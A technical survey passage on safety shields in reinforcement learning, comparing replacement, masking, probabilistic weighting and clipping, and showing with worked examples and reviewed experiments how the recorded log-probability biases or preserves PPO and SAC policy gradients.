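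For PPO, the corrected-action result depends on which log-probability is recorded. Hamilton and colleagues write it as $\log p(u_{act})$, where $u_{act}$ is the executed action, and define it as the log-probability of selecting an action under the current policy. So PPO recomputed the log-probability of the executed action under the agent's unshielded policy, which is the executed-action update analyzed above. This inference is based on the formula because the code had not been released when the paper appeared.

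### The pendulum

The agent applies a torque to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. The reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, the maximum return is 1,000, and an episode ends at once if the pendulum leaves the allowed range. The average returns were:

| Setting | PPO, shield on | PPO, shield off | SAC, shield on | SAC, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
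| Baseline | 988 | 987 | 983 | 983 |
| Shield only | 988 | 988 | 984 | 983 |
| Shield with penalty | 988 | 988 | 984 | 984 |
| Corrected action | 851 | 307 | 985 | 985 |

The PPO agents trained on corrected actions scored 851, with a standard deviation of 52. They still needed about 28 interventions per episode after training, while the other PPO agents needed none. Without the shield, the corrected-action agents kept the pendulum in range for only 65 steps on average.

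SAC can safely train on the executed action because its updates don't depend on how likely the policy was to choose that action. To improve the policy, it samples fresh actions and judges them with its learned action values. The trained SAC agents almost never triggered the shield.

Hamilton and colleagues list a discount factor of 0 and a $\lambda$ of 0 for PPO on the pendulum, but a discount factor of 0.99 for SAC. If the list is correct, PPO treated every step as a separate problem, and its advantage was the immediate reward minus the value estimate. The task would then closely resemble the three-action example, and errors in predicting later rewards would not have contributed to PPO's poor result.

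### Spacecraft docking

In the docking tasks, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 meters from another spacecraft. It has to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 meters per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft gets closer. The agent receives a reward of 1 for docking, a small reward for getting closer, and a penalty of 1 for crashing, leaving the area or running out of time.

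PPO shows a stronger version of the pattern seen on the pendulum. The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a successful docking, first with the shield on and then with it off. For the penalized baseline, it gives the result with the shield off.

| Task and shield | Penalized baseline | Shield only | Shield with penalty | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 68 | 85 / 83 | 88 / 89 | 0 / 0 |
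| 2D, implicit simplex | 93 | 92 / 34 | 73 / 46 | 2 / 0 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 69 | 96 / 23 | 93 / 80 | 0 / 0 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 76 | 96 / 19 | 95 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 89 | 60 / 55 | 94 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 79 | 50 / 44 | 89 / 92 | 3 / 0 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 89 | 68 / 54 | 89 / 89 | 0 / 0 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 80 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

The last row can't be used to compare the settings because the 3D implicit ASIF evidently controlled the spacecraft whatever action the agent proposed. It intervened at practically every step, and with the shield on, the three shielded settings had identical returns to four decimal places.

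The first column gives a rough idea of the noise. The penalized baseline trains without a shield, so its four 2D results are in effect repetitions of one experiment, and they range from 68 to 93 percent. Differences of 10 or 20 points elsewhere in the table therefore mean little. With corrected actions, the results drop to between 0 and 3 percent in all seven usable comparisons, which is far too large a drop to be noise of this kind.

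The SAC results can't confirm or refute the pattern, because SAC hardly learned to dock in any setting. Its best success rate was 11 percent, from a baseline trained without the shield and tested with it on. Its corrected-action agents docked in 2 to 6 percent of runs. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

Success rates are a fairer measure here than returns, because the test returns include the safety penalties even for agents that never saw them in training, and the penalty for speeding is large. The shields also didn't prevent all speeding. Several groups of agents averaged returns of −20 or less with the shield on, and all the other deductions together can bring a return down to only about −3, so these agents must have exceeded the speed limit.

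### Biased updates or poor exploration

The difference in what PPO records must trigger its failure with corrected actions, because the shield-only setting is otherwise identical. The shield-only agents had the same shield and the same task, and they docked in 50 to 96 percent of runs in the seven usable comparisons. This result counts against the explanation given by Hamilton and colleagues, who attribute the failure to exploration. They argue that the shield intervened so much near the safety boundary that the agents could not try other options.

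The size of the corrections suggests that this happens because the agents proposed forces far outside the permitted range. Each component of the thrust is supposed to lie between −1 and 1, so two permitted actions can be at most 2.8 apart in two dimensions and 3.5 in three. With explicit simplex and corrected actions, the average correction was 12.8 in 2D and 19.5 in 3D.

The Gaussian example above predicts this kind of drift whenever the executed action has a negative advantage. PPO's network had a linear output layer, which doesn't limit the mean. SAC's output function kept actions in a fixed range, and its corrections in the same 2D setting averaged 0.45.

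The runs without a shield support the same conclusion. In these runs, the 2D explicit-simplex agents trained on corrected actions lasted 18 steps on average and had a return of about −23. Given the speeding penalty, these figures imply they flew roughly 10 meters per second above the limit. At the stated maximum thrust, they could barely have reached 2 meters per second in that time, so the simulation seems to have executed proposed actions that exceeded the thrust limit.

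Exploration probably still matters once the drift has begun. With the shield on, the same agents' episodes averaged 371 steps, and the shield overrode the agent's action in nearly all of them. By then the data consisted almost entirely of the backup controller's actions, from which PPO could learn little about docking. The experiment cannot separate the damage caused directly by the biased gradient from the damage caused by this later loss of variety. One could do so by training with the proposed-action update and computing the executed-action gradient on the same batches for comparison. Hamilton and colleagues report outcomes such as returns and interventions, but not gradients.

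### Whether on-policy learners gain more from a shield

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods benefit more than off-policy methods from training with a shield. This is compatible with PPO's collapse because the benefit appears when PPO records the proposed action. They report that recording the corrected action instead stopped PPO from improving in almost all experiments. They explain the benefit by saying that PPO builds on what its current policy already does, so a shield that steers it toward success also shapes what it learns next. SAC depends more on trying unfamiliar actions, which a shield prevents near the boundary.

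The docking results support the claim for agents that keep their shield after training. Without penalties, PPO agents trained with a shield docked more often under that shield than agents trained without one. The gain was 15 to 47 percentage points in the seven usable comparisons.

The case is weaker for agents that will later fly without a shield. With the shield off, only two differences between the penalized settings exceed the 25-point spread among the repeated baselines. Both favor training without a shield, though one comes from the faulty 3D implicit ASIF. Hamilton and colleagues likewise rank the penalized baseline first overall, but recommend the shield with a penalty when training itself has to be safe. They also consider a well-designed reward more important than safe exploration.

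Off-policy learning can work with a shield, despite SAC's failure at docking. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), SAC trained under two kinds of safety filter eventually performed as well as ordinary SAC or better. Filtering also sped up learning on one task by cutting out unsafe exploration, though the gain was smaller on another. The paper's theorem requires the filter to be sufficiently permissive.

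### Dependence on the shield

An agent depends on its shield if its performance drops sharply when the shield is removed. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes develop this dependence, more often with PPO than with SAC, and that it varies with the random seed. On the pendulum, PPO agents that recorded their proposed actions showed no dependence. In 2D docking, removing the implicit simplex shield lowered success from 92 to 34 percent for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 percent for agents trained with one.

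Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions that the shield replaces with good ones, which is enough to explain the result without a biased gradient.

An agent can also depend on the shield for safety even if its success rate barely changes without it. The 2D explicit-simplex agents trained without a penalty docked 85 percent of the time with the shield and 83 percent without it. But without the shield, they broke a safety constraint on about 155 steps per episode, compared with about one for agents trained with the penalty.

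Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit simplex as the best shield to train with. When they tested agents from the penalized docking runs without the shield, ASIF agents began to dock successfully earlier, but simplex agents reached high returns sooner. They suggest that simplex lets the agent gather more varied data because it intervenes only at the last moment, while ASIF keeps pushing the agent away from the boundary. In 2D docking with a penalty, the trained agents triggered explicit simplex about once per episode and explicit ASIF about 199 times.

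The size of the penalties may explain part of this difference. The penalty for each intervention was only 0.001, so even 199 of them added up to about 0.2, little compared with the reward of 1 for docking. The penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step, and the penalized settings seem to have applied both. An agent therefore had a strong reason to slow down by itself if its shield let some speeding through, but lost almost no reward by relying on a shield that stopped all speeding.

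The results for the 2D implicit simplex shield fit this account. Judging by the returns, the shield prevented speeding even without a penalty, and adding the penalty reduced interventions only from 137 to 108 per episode. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

### A quadrotor with a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, did vary the penalty. They trained PPO to fly a small four-rotor drone along a figure eight, with five random seeds per setting. Their shield is a model predictive safety filter, which uses a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead at each step. Of the actions that still let the drone reach a set of safe states, it picks the one closest to PPO's proposal. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure eight, so following the path exactly would have broken the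 constraints.

They state that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, while an off-policy one may store either the proposed action or the shield's replacement. All their PPO agents stored proposed actions, so the experiments show that PPO can learn well from these under a shield, but don't test PPO with the replacements stored instead.

The study compares three changes to training, alone and in every combination:

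- *Filtering actions* puts the filter between the agent and the drone.
- *Penalizing corrections* deducts $\alpha$ times the squared distance between the proposed and the filtered action from the reward.
- *Safe reset* starts episodes only from states where the filter can find a safe plan.

An agent can receive the penalty without being filtered. The filter still computes a correction, but the drone executes the action the agent proposed. This separates the effect of the penalty from that of the override, which many ablations don't do. *Learning When to Act* (2026), for example, trains controllers that also decide how long to wait before the next control update, and its ablation removes the override and the penalty together. On a cart-pole task, the average wait then fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, but either change could have caused the drop.

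For the quadrotor, penalizing corrections reduced constraint violations during training and led to higher returns and smoother flight. Safe reset made learning much faster, and filtering brought violations close to zero. Combining all three gave the best return. Agents trained with filtering and safe reset reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than ordinary PPO, although a training step with all three changes took about five times as long to compute. Filtering and safe reset both change which states the agent visits, so learning speed here doesn't measure how accurate the gradient was.

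The next table gives average returns in simulation, out of a maximum of 250, for ordinary PPO and for PPO with all three changes:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200 ± 17 | 222 ± 14 |
| Ordinary PPO, best penalty for violations | 210 ± 14 | 222 ± 11 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 ± 14 | 11 ± 16 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 ± 14 | 31 ± 45 |
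| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 ± 14 | 211 ± 50 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 ± 13 | 202 ± 19 |

With the filter on, the best agents beat ordinary PPO by about 7 percent and PPO with a well-chosen violation penalty by about 2 percent, which are small differences compared with the spread. The column without the filter shows that the agents' dependence on it varies strongly with the penalty. At $\alpha = 1$, removing the filter wiped out most of the return. At $\alpha = 10$, removing it no longer lowered the average return, but the spread was large, so performance was still unreliable. All groups violated constraints without the filter, though less often at higher penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter always stays on, in which case a designer can accept the dependence at $\alpha = 1$.

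They then tested controllers on a real Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor, with five flights per setting and the filter on. Out of a maximum return of 375, ordinary PPO scored 264, PPO with a penalty for violations scored 312, and PPO with all three changes and $\alpha = 1$ scored 316. The penalty alone, with no filter in training, therefore gave most of the improvement. The filter made a clearer difference to constraint violations during training, which occurred on 48 percent of steps for ordinary PPO, 14 percent with the penalty and 6 percent with all three changes. Some violations remained because the filter treated its constraints as soft so that it could always find a solution. All training took place in simulation, so the flights did not test learning on the drone itself.

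## Removing or down-weighting unsafe actions before sampling

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent samples, so the agent executes the action it sampled and there is only one action to record. The recorded log-probability can still be wrong, because the agent samples from the masked distribution rather than the one the network outputs.

### How a mask changes the policy and its gradient

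An agent with a mask goes through four steps each time it acts:

1. The network computes a logit for every action.
2. The shield checks every action and sets the logits of the unsafe ones to a large negative number, such as $-10^8$.
3. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Unsafe actions get practically zero, and the others grow in proportion so that they sum to one again.
4. The agent samples from these probabilities and stores the action's masked log-probability for the update.

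In the three-action problem, the network gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $c$ is unsafe. With $c$ masked, the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and $b$ with probability 0.375. The expected return is 1.625, and the usual softmax formula gives its gradient:

$$\nabla J = \big(0.625\,(2 - 1.625),\; 0.375\,(1 - 1.625),\; 0\big) = (0.234,\; -0.234,\; 0)$$

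An update that uses the masked log-probability equals this vector on average. The masked scores are $(0.375, -0.375, 0)$ for $a$ and $(-0.625, 0.625, 0)$ for $b$. They average to zero under the masked policy, so subtracting a baseline adds no bias.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that, in general, the policy-gradient theorem applies to a masked policy. In each state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's parameters. The proof relies on the mask depending only on the state and not on those parameters.

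With replacement, the same network gives a different policy, whose return is 1.5 and whose gradient is $(0.25, -0.15, -0.10)$. Each gradient is correct for its own policy. The logit of $c$ affects the return under replacement because the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $c$. Its derivative is zero under a mask because it has no effect on what the agent does.

The masked policy also matches the agent that keeps drawing until it gets a safe action, which had the same return and average update. Masking needs only one draw, and its update is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which unsafe actions were drawn before the safe one.

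### What PPO has to store

PPO has to store the mask with each step and apply it to both log-probabilities in the importance ratio.

Let $Z$ be the total probability that the network gives to safe actions, here 0.8. The masked probability of a safe action is its original probability divided by $Z$. If the implementation forgets the mask on one side of the ratio, every ratio in that state is off by the same factor:

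| Old log-probability | New log-probability | Starting ratio | First update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | 1 | Correct |
| Masked | Unmasked | 0.8 | All samples start at the lower edge of the clip range |
| Unmasked | Masked | 1.25 | Samples with a positive advantage contribute no gradient |

If the network in the second row were slightly less safe and gave unsafe actions a total probability of 0.3, the ratio would start at 0.7, and clipping would remove every sample with a negative advantage. PPO would learn only from actions that went better than expected. The error is hard to spot because $Z$ varies between states, and the ratio is correct wherever the mask removes nothing.

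The entropy bonus, which many PPO implementations add to keep the policy from becoming predictable too early, should also use the masked probabilities. If the bonus used the unmasked probabilities, it would raise the logit of $c$ in this example, because $c$ is less likely than the other two.

### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

An implementation can also use the mask for sampling and then leave it out of both log-probabilities. The ratio starts at 1, so nothing looks wrong. But the masked log-probability is $\log \pi(a) - \log Z$, and this update drops the second term, whose gradient is

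$$\nabla \log Z = (0.125,\; 0.075,\; -0.2)$$

The omission changes the average update by $(1.625 - \beta)$ times this vector, where $\beta$ is the baseline. With the exact baseline of 1.625, the change is zero and the first gradient is correct. With $\beta = 0$, the update becomes $(0.438, -0.113, -0.325)$. With $\beta = 2$, it becomes $(0.188, -0.263, 0.075)$, which raises the logit of the unsafe action.

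An exact baseline helps with masking because a mask scales up the probabilities of all safe actions by the same factor. It did not fix the executed-action update under replacement, which gives extra probability only to the substitute action.

Even with an exact baseline, the two updates agree only on the first step. Suppose that step moves the network's probabilities to $(0.55, 0.25, 0.2)$. On the next pass over the same data, the gradient for the logit of $c$ is −0.0125 in the unmasked update and still zero in the masked one. If the probability of $c$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while $a$ and $b$ keep their proportions, the agent behaves exactly as before and the masked ratios stay at 1, but the unmasked ratios rise to 1.125, more than halfway to the clipping limit.

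### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared the correct update with this faulty one in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controls a worker that earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. An action has eight components, and the mask covers two of them: which unit should act and which it should attack. The mask removes only illegal choices, which the game would ignore anyway, so the experiment tests how well PPO learns with a mask, not safety.

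The difficulty grows with the map. Usually only two units can act, so a random choice of unit is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO for 500,000 steps with four random seeds per setting. Besides the two kinds of masking, they tested four sizes of penalty for invalid actions, from 0 to −1, and they tested the correctly masked agents again without their mask. The average returns were:

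| Map | Mask in sampling and update | Mask in sampling only | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on every map except the smallest. Most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions, but they hardly ever harvested anything. The largest penalty gave the worst results, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to the penalty discouraging exploration.

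Leaving the mask out of the update barely affected the final return. On the smallest map it helped, because the agents learned to cross the map for extra resources, but with four seeds and one map, this improvement may be luck. Leaving the mask out also slowed learning. Agents trained with the mask in both sampling and the update reached a return of 40 after 9 percent of training on the smallest map and 18 percent on the largest. Agents with the mask in sampling only needed 12 and 49 percent.

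The faulty update also made the policy change much more from one update to the next than in any other setting. Huang and Ontañón measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ more. They warn that such large changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

The value of $Z$ may explain the high divergence. On the largest map, an untrained network gives valid units a total probability of about 1/288. An update without the mask can increase this total many times over by moving probability away from invalid units, without changing the masked policy. If the divergence was measured with the same unmasked probabilities as the update, part of it came from changes that never affected the game. A wrong baseline also causes more bias when $Z$ is small. The PPO implementation used in the experiments subtracts each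 batch's mean advantage, which removes the error on average but not in each state.

This is much milder than the effect on PPO in the docking experiments, where recording the executed action almost entirely stopped it from learning. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the arithmetic also suggests that masking has a milder effect, since a mask doesn't distort the choice among safe actions.

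### Masking continuous actions

Continuous actions have no list of logits to mask. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the allowed actions in each state form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. They developed three masks for such sets and derived the log-probability that PPO needs for each.

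The *ray mask* maps the whole action space into the safe set by moving each sampled action along a straight line toward the set's center. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from 0 to 0.5, so the center is 0.25. Above the center, the action space extends for 0.75 and the safe set for 0.25, so the mask divides each action's distance from the center by three. A sample of 1 becomes 0.5, and a sample of 0.4 becomes 0.3 even though it was already safe.

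Different samples always lead to different executed actions, so the probability density of the executed action is the density of the sample times a factor that accounts for the squeezing, which is 3 in this example. The factor doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it has no effect on the score and cancels out of PPO's ratio. PPO can therefore use the log-probability of the original sample.

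The *generator mask* works with zonotopes, which are convex shapes built from a center $m$ and several vectors called generators. Each point in the shape is the center plus a weighted sum of the generators, with weights between −1 and 1. The agent chooses the weights. If it draws them from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the columns of a matrix $G$ are the generators, the executed action is

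$$a \sim \mathcal{N}\big(G\mu + m,\; G\Sigma G^{\top}\big)$$

and PPO uses the log-probability from this distribution. There are usually more generators than action dimensions, so many sets of weights lead to the same action. The formula adds up their probabilities, just as $\log(\pi_b + \pi_c)$ did for the two proposals that led to $b$. It does not account for Gaussian weights outside the range from −1 to 1, which an implementation has to prevent separately if the action must be safe.

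The *distributional mask* is the closest equivalent of masking logits. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest. Sampling requires a random walk inside the set, with $N^3$ steps per $N$-dimensional action. The log-probability is again $\log \pi(a) - \log Z$, where $Z$ is now an integral over the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute the gradient of this integral for zonotopes, so they treated $Z$ as a constant. This is the same omission as applying the mask only during sampling, and they acknowledge that it adds an off-policy bias.

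Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four control tasks, with ten seeds each. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Ordinary PPO had an average return of −71, compared with −20 for the ray mask, 19 for the generator mask and −14 for the distributional mask, all with standard deviations of about 20. On two quadrotor tasks, all three masks scored well above ordinary PPO and within 0.05 of one another. The missing gradient therefore did not visibly reduce the final returns, although Stolz and colleagues suspect that it slows convergence slightly. They say the practical benefit of the correct gradient could be minor and call for tests on more tasks.

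In the fourth task, a simulated walking robot had a limit on its total power. About 92 percent of the possible actions broke the limit, and each violation ended the episode, so ordinary PPO learned nothing. The ray mask reached an average return of 1,942 and the generator mask 1,444, though both varied a lot between runs. The generator mask probably did worse because the agent had to choose 36 weights for only six action dimensions. Training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long as with ordinary PPO, and training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

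### Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

A mask either allows or blocks each action, but a sensor may only report that an obstacle is likely. Yang and colleagues built their probabilistic logic shields for this case. In one of their examples, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \cdot 0.9 = 0.28$. The designer writes such rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities, and the program calculates $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ for every action.

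The shielded policy multiplies the probability of each action by its probability of being safe and rescales the results:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

Multiplying each action's probability by $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ and renormalizing is the same as adding $\log P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ to its logit before the softmax. The added term is 0 for an action that is certain to be safe and minus infinity for one that is certain to be unsafe, which is equivalent to masking the unsafe action. If $c$ in the three-action problem were safe with probability 0.25 and the other two actions were certain to be safe, the shielded policy would be $(0.588, 0.353, 0.059)$.

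The safety probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the score is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The last term does the job of $\log Z$ in masking. Both log-probabilities in PPO's ratio have to come from $\pi^+$.

The agent can still choose $c$, so it can learn from the reward that follows. It may also learn to prefer $c$ if that action is risky but profitable. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss,

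$$L = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

which training minimizes with a weight $\alpha$ alongside the usual objective. In the example, the probability of a safe action is 0.85 before shielding and 0.956 after it, so the loss is 0.045. Its gradient lowers the logit of $c$ even on steps where the agent chose something else, because the program evaluates every action each time.

The experiments used two games about collecting stars while avoiding fire and a car-racing game, with five seeds and 600,000 training steps. One baseline was a rejection shield whose updates use the unshielded log-probability. With perfect sensors, the new method caused 50 percent fewer violations than ordinary PPO and 26 percent fewer than the rejection shield. The figures were almost the same with noisy sensors. The new method's returns were similar to or slightly higher than those of the other methods.

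The lower violation count cannot be credited to the corrected log-probability alone, because the method also uses soft weights and a safety loss. Adding the safety loss to the shielded policy gradient reduced violations by 11 percent with perfect sensors and 16 percent with noisy ones. In car racing, the rejection shield led to 18 percent more violations than ordinary PPO even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum, a problem that a corrected log-probability would not have fixed. Huang and Ontañón's experiment isolates the effect of the log-probability better, because two of its settings differ only in the log-probability.

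Soft weights also give a weaker guarantee than a mask. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) applies the method to several PPO agents at once and guarantees that each agent becomes safer in expectation, not at every step.

### Looking further ahead

A shield that considers only the next step can let the agent into a dead end. Yang and colleagues extended their logic program for the Pacman-style game to look up to four steps ahead. Looking three steps ahead instead of one lowered the normalized violation count from 0.82 to 0.57, but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds per evaluation, and they report no training results for that version.

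*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* avoids this problem by learning the long-term risk from experience. The agent chooses between *options*, short routines such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". An option's safety is the probability that all its steps are safe. For example, three steps that are each safe with probability 0.9 give 0.729. A learned safety critic estimates an option's safety. After each step, it moves its estimate toward the safety of that step times the estimated safety of the rest of the option. The shield then weights the options with the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for actions, and PPO trains the policy over options.

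The method was tested in a simulated city, with ten seeds per setting. On a map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its last move instead of the chosen one, PPO with shielded options had 75 percent fewer violations than PPO with one-step shielding. With a critic trained beforehand, the reduction was 98 percent, but that critic used extra data. On a larger map that required a long detour, one-step shielding also kept violations low, but its agents never learned to reach the goal. The designers supplied the options and safety rules, and the sensors had no noise.

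If the safety critic keeps learning during training, its estimates change between collecting the data and updating the policy. The implementation therefore has to store the safety probabilities it used for sampling, just as it would store a mask. Otherwise PPO's ratio will be wrong, because it will change even when the policy has not.

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk over a whole run, for example to a 5 percent chance that Pacman ever meets the ghost. It tracks how much of this risk the agent may still take. Suppose that 0.05 is left, and that the worst-case risk is 0.01 after one action and 0.21 after another. The agent may then choose the riskier action at most 20 percent of the time, because $0.8 \cdot 0.01 + 0.2 \cdot 0.21 = 0.05$.

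The shield restricts probability distributions over actions instead of single actions, so PPO has to choose a distribution. It does this by picking two actions and the probability of each, and a random draw then decides which one the environment receives. PPO computes its ratio from the log-probability of the chosen distribution and treats the draw as part of the environment.

If the mixture is too risky, the implementation substitutes a precomputed safe distribution, so even PPO on a restricted action space can involve replacement. Because the substitute depends only on the state and the remaining risk, PPO can record the mixture it proposed without biasing the gradient if it observes both.

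Building the shield does not require the environment's exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each one from samples and plan for the worst case within these ranges. In six test environments with three seeds each, the resulting shields met their safety limits, while shields built from single best estimates often failed when samples were scarce. Agents using the worst-case shields earned lower rewards at first but caught up as the number of samples grew. With too few samples, a worst-case shield sometimes could not be built. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, too few to verify a limit of 5 percent or less, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the measurements do.

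### What masking costs

Masking requires the whole set of safe actions before the agent samples, whereas a shield that replaces actions checks only one proposal per step. Finding that set is easy with three actions, but on the largest µRTS map, the eight components of an action allow about three billion combinations. Huang and Ontañón therefore masked two components separately instead of checking every combination. Separate masks can't forbid a dangerous combination of two choices while still allowing each choice in other combinations.

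Stolz and colleagues found the same limitation with a quadrotor whose two rotors jointly determine how it moves. When they described its safe actions with a separate range for each rotor, there was often no solution. More flexible shapes solved this, but they take longer to compute, and the extra time can outweigh the benefit of needing less data. Convex sets also cannot represent safe actions that include passing an obstacle on the left or right but exclude driving straight at it.

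An implementation also needs to handle states where no action passes the check. If it sets every logit to the same large negative number, the softmax makes all actions equally likely, and the agent picks an unsafe one at random.

The other drawback is that the agent learns nothing about the masked actions. Suppose training raises the logit of $a$ by 1 and lowers that of $b$ by 1. The masked agent now chooses $a$ 92 percent of the time. The logit of the masked action $c$ has not changed, so without the mask the agent would choose $c$ 12 percent of the time. In a neural network, the logit of $c$ does change, because all actions share parameters, but training does not specifically lower it.

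When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, agents on the largest map selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps, and their return fell from 40 to 17. They still did far better than agents trained with penalties instead of a mask, which had never learned to harvest.

During masked training, a loss of $-\log Z$ would discourage unsafe actions because it uses the probabilities before masking. In the three-action problem, minimizing it lowers the logit of $c$ without the agent ever having to try that action. A penalty for proposing $c$ would not help, because the masked agent never proposes it. The safety loss of Yang and colleagues would not help either, because it uses the probabilities after shielding and is therefore always zero under a hard mask.

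## Projecting actions onto a safe set without biasing the gradient

Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so when actions are continuous, infinitely many proposals can lead to the same executed action. The simplest projection is clipping to a bound, which is common because real motors have a maximum torque, and which can be worked out by hand.

### Clipping a Gaussian action

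An example task has one state and one step. The policy is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean $m$, currently 1, and a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. The agent proposes $a$, the shield executes $b = \min(a, 1)$, and the reward equals $b$.

The expected return is about 0.80. Raising the mean slightly shifts every proposal up by the same amount, which raises the reward only if the proposal was below 1. The true gradient is therefore the probability of a proposal below the bound:

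$$\frac{dJ}{dm} = P(a < 1) = 0.50$$

The score of an action $x$ with respect to the mean is $(x - m)/0.5^2 = 4(x - 1)$. Writing the proposal as $a = 1 + 0.5z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, gives it a score of $2z$. The proposed-action update then has two parts:

$$\text{clipped samples: } \mathbb{E}\big[1 \cdot 2z \cdot \mathbb{1}_{z>0}\big] = 0.798$$

$$\text{other samples: } \mathbb{E}\big[(1 + 0.5z) \cdot 2z \cdot \mathbb{1}_{z<0}\big] = -0.798 + 0.5 = -0.298$$

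They add up to 0.50, the true gradient.

An executed-action update uses the score of $b$. For a clipped sample, $b$ is 1, which is also the mean, so its score is zero and the sample contributes nothing. Only the −0.298 is left, and the update lowers the mean when it should raise it. Subtracting a baseline $\beta$ from the reward adds $0.798\,\beta$ to this figure:

| Update | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.80$ (exact) | $\beta = 1$ |
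|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Executed action | −0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

As in the three-action problem, the bias disappears only when the baseline equals the substitute action's reward, which is 1 here. The exact baseline corrects the gradient's sign but leaves its magnitude about a third too small. If we subtract 3 from every reward and use no baseline, the executed-action update becomes 2.10, which is four times too large.

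### The clipped action policy gradient

The proposed-action update is correct on average but noisier than necessary. The shield executes 1 whether the agent proposes 1.1 or 2.5, so both proposals earn the same reward, but their scores are 0.4 and 6. This difference adds noise to the update without adding information about the task.

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise by giving all proposals beyond a bound the same score, namely the gradient of the log-probability of landing beyond it. For an upper bound of 1, the log-probability becomes

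$$\begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } a < 1 \\ \log P_\theta(a \geq 1 \mid s) & \text{if } a \geq 1 \end{cases}$$

In the example, the probability of landing beyond the bound is 0.5, and the gradient of its logarithm is 1.596. The half of the samples that land there have this score and a reward of 1, so they contribute $0.5 \cdot 1.596 = 0.798$, as before. The other samples still contribute −0.298, so the total is still 0.50.

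This works for any policy density that lets us swap the derivative and the integral:

$$\int_1^\infty \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta \, da = \nabla \int_1^\infty \pi_\theta \, da = \nabla P_\theta(a \geq 1) = P_\theta(a \geq 1)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(a \geq 1)$$

The new score is the average of the old scores over all proposals beyond the bound. Replacing varying numbers with their average leaves their mean unchanged and lowers the mean of their squares, so the variance falls. Fujita and Maeda prove that this happens unless the original score was already constant beyond each bound. This averaging is the continuous version of using $\log(\pi_b + \pi_c)$ in the three-action problem.

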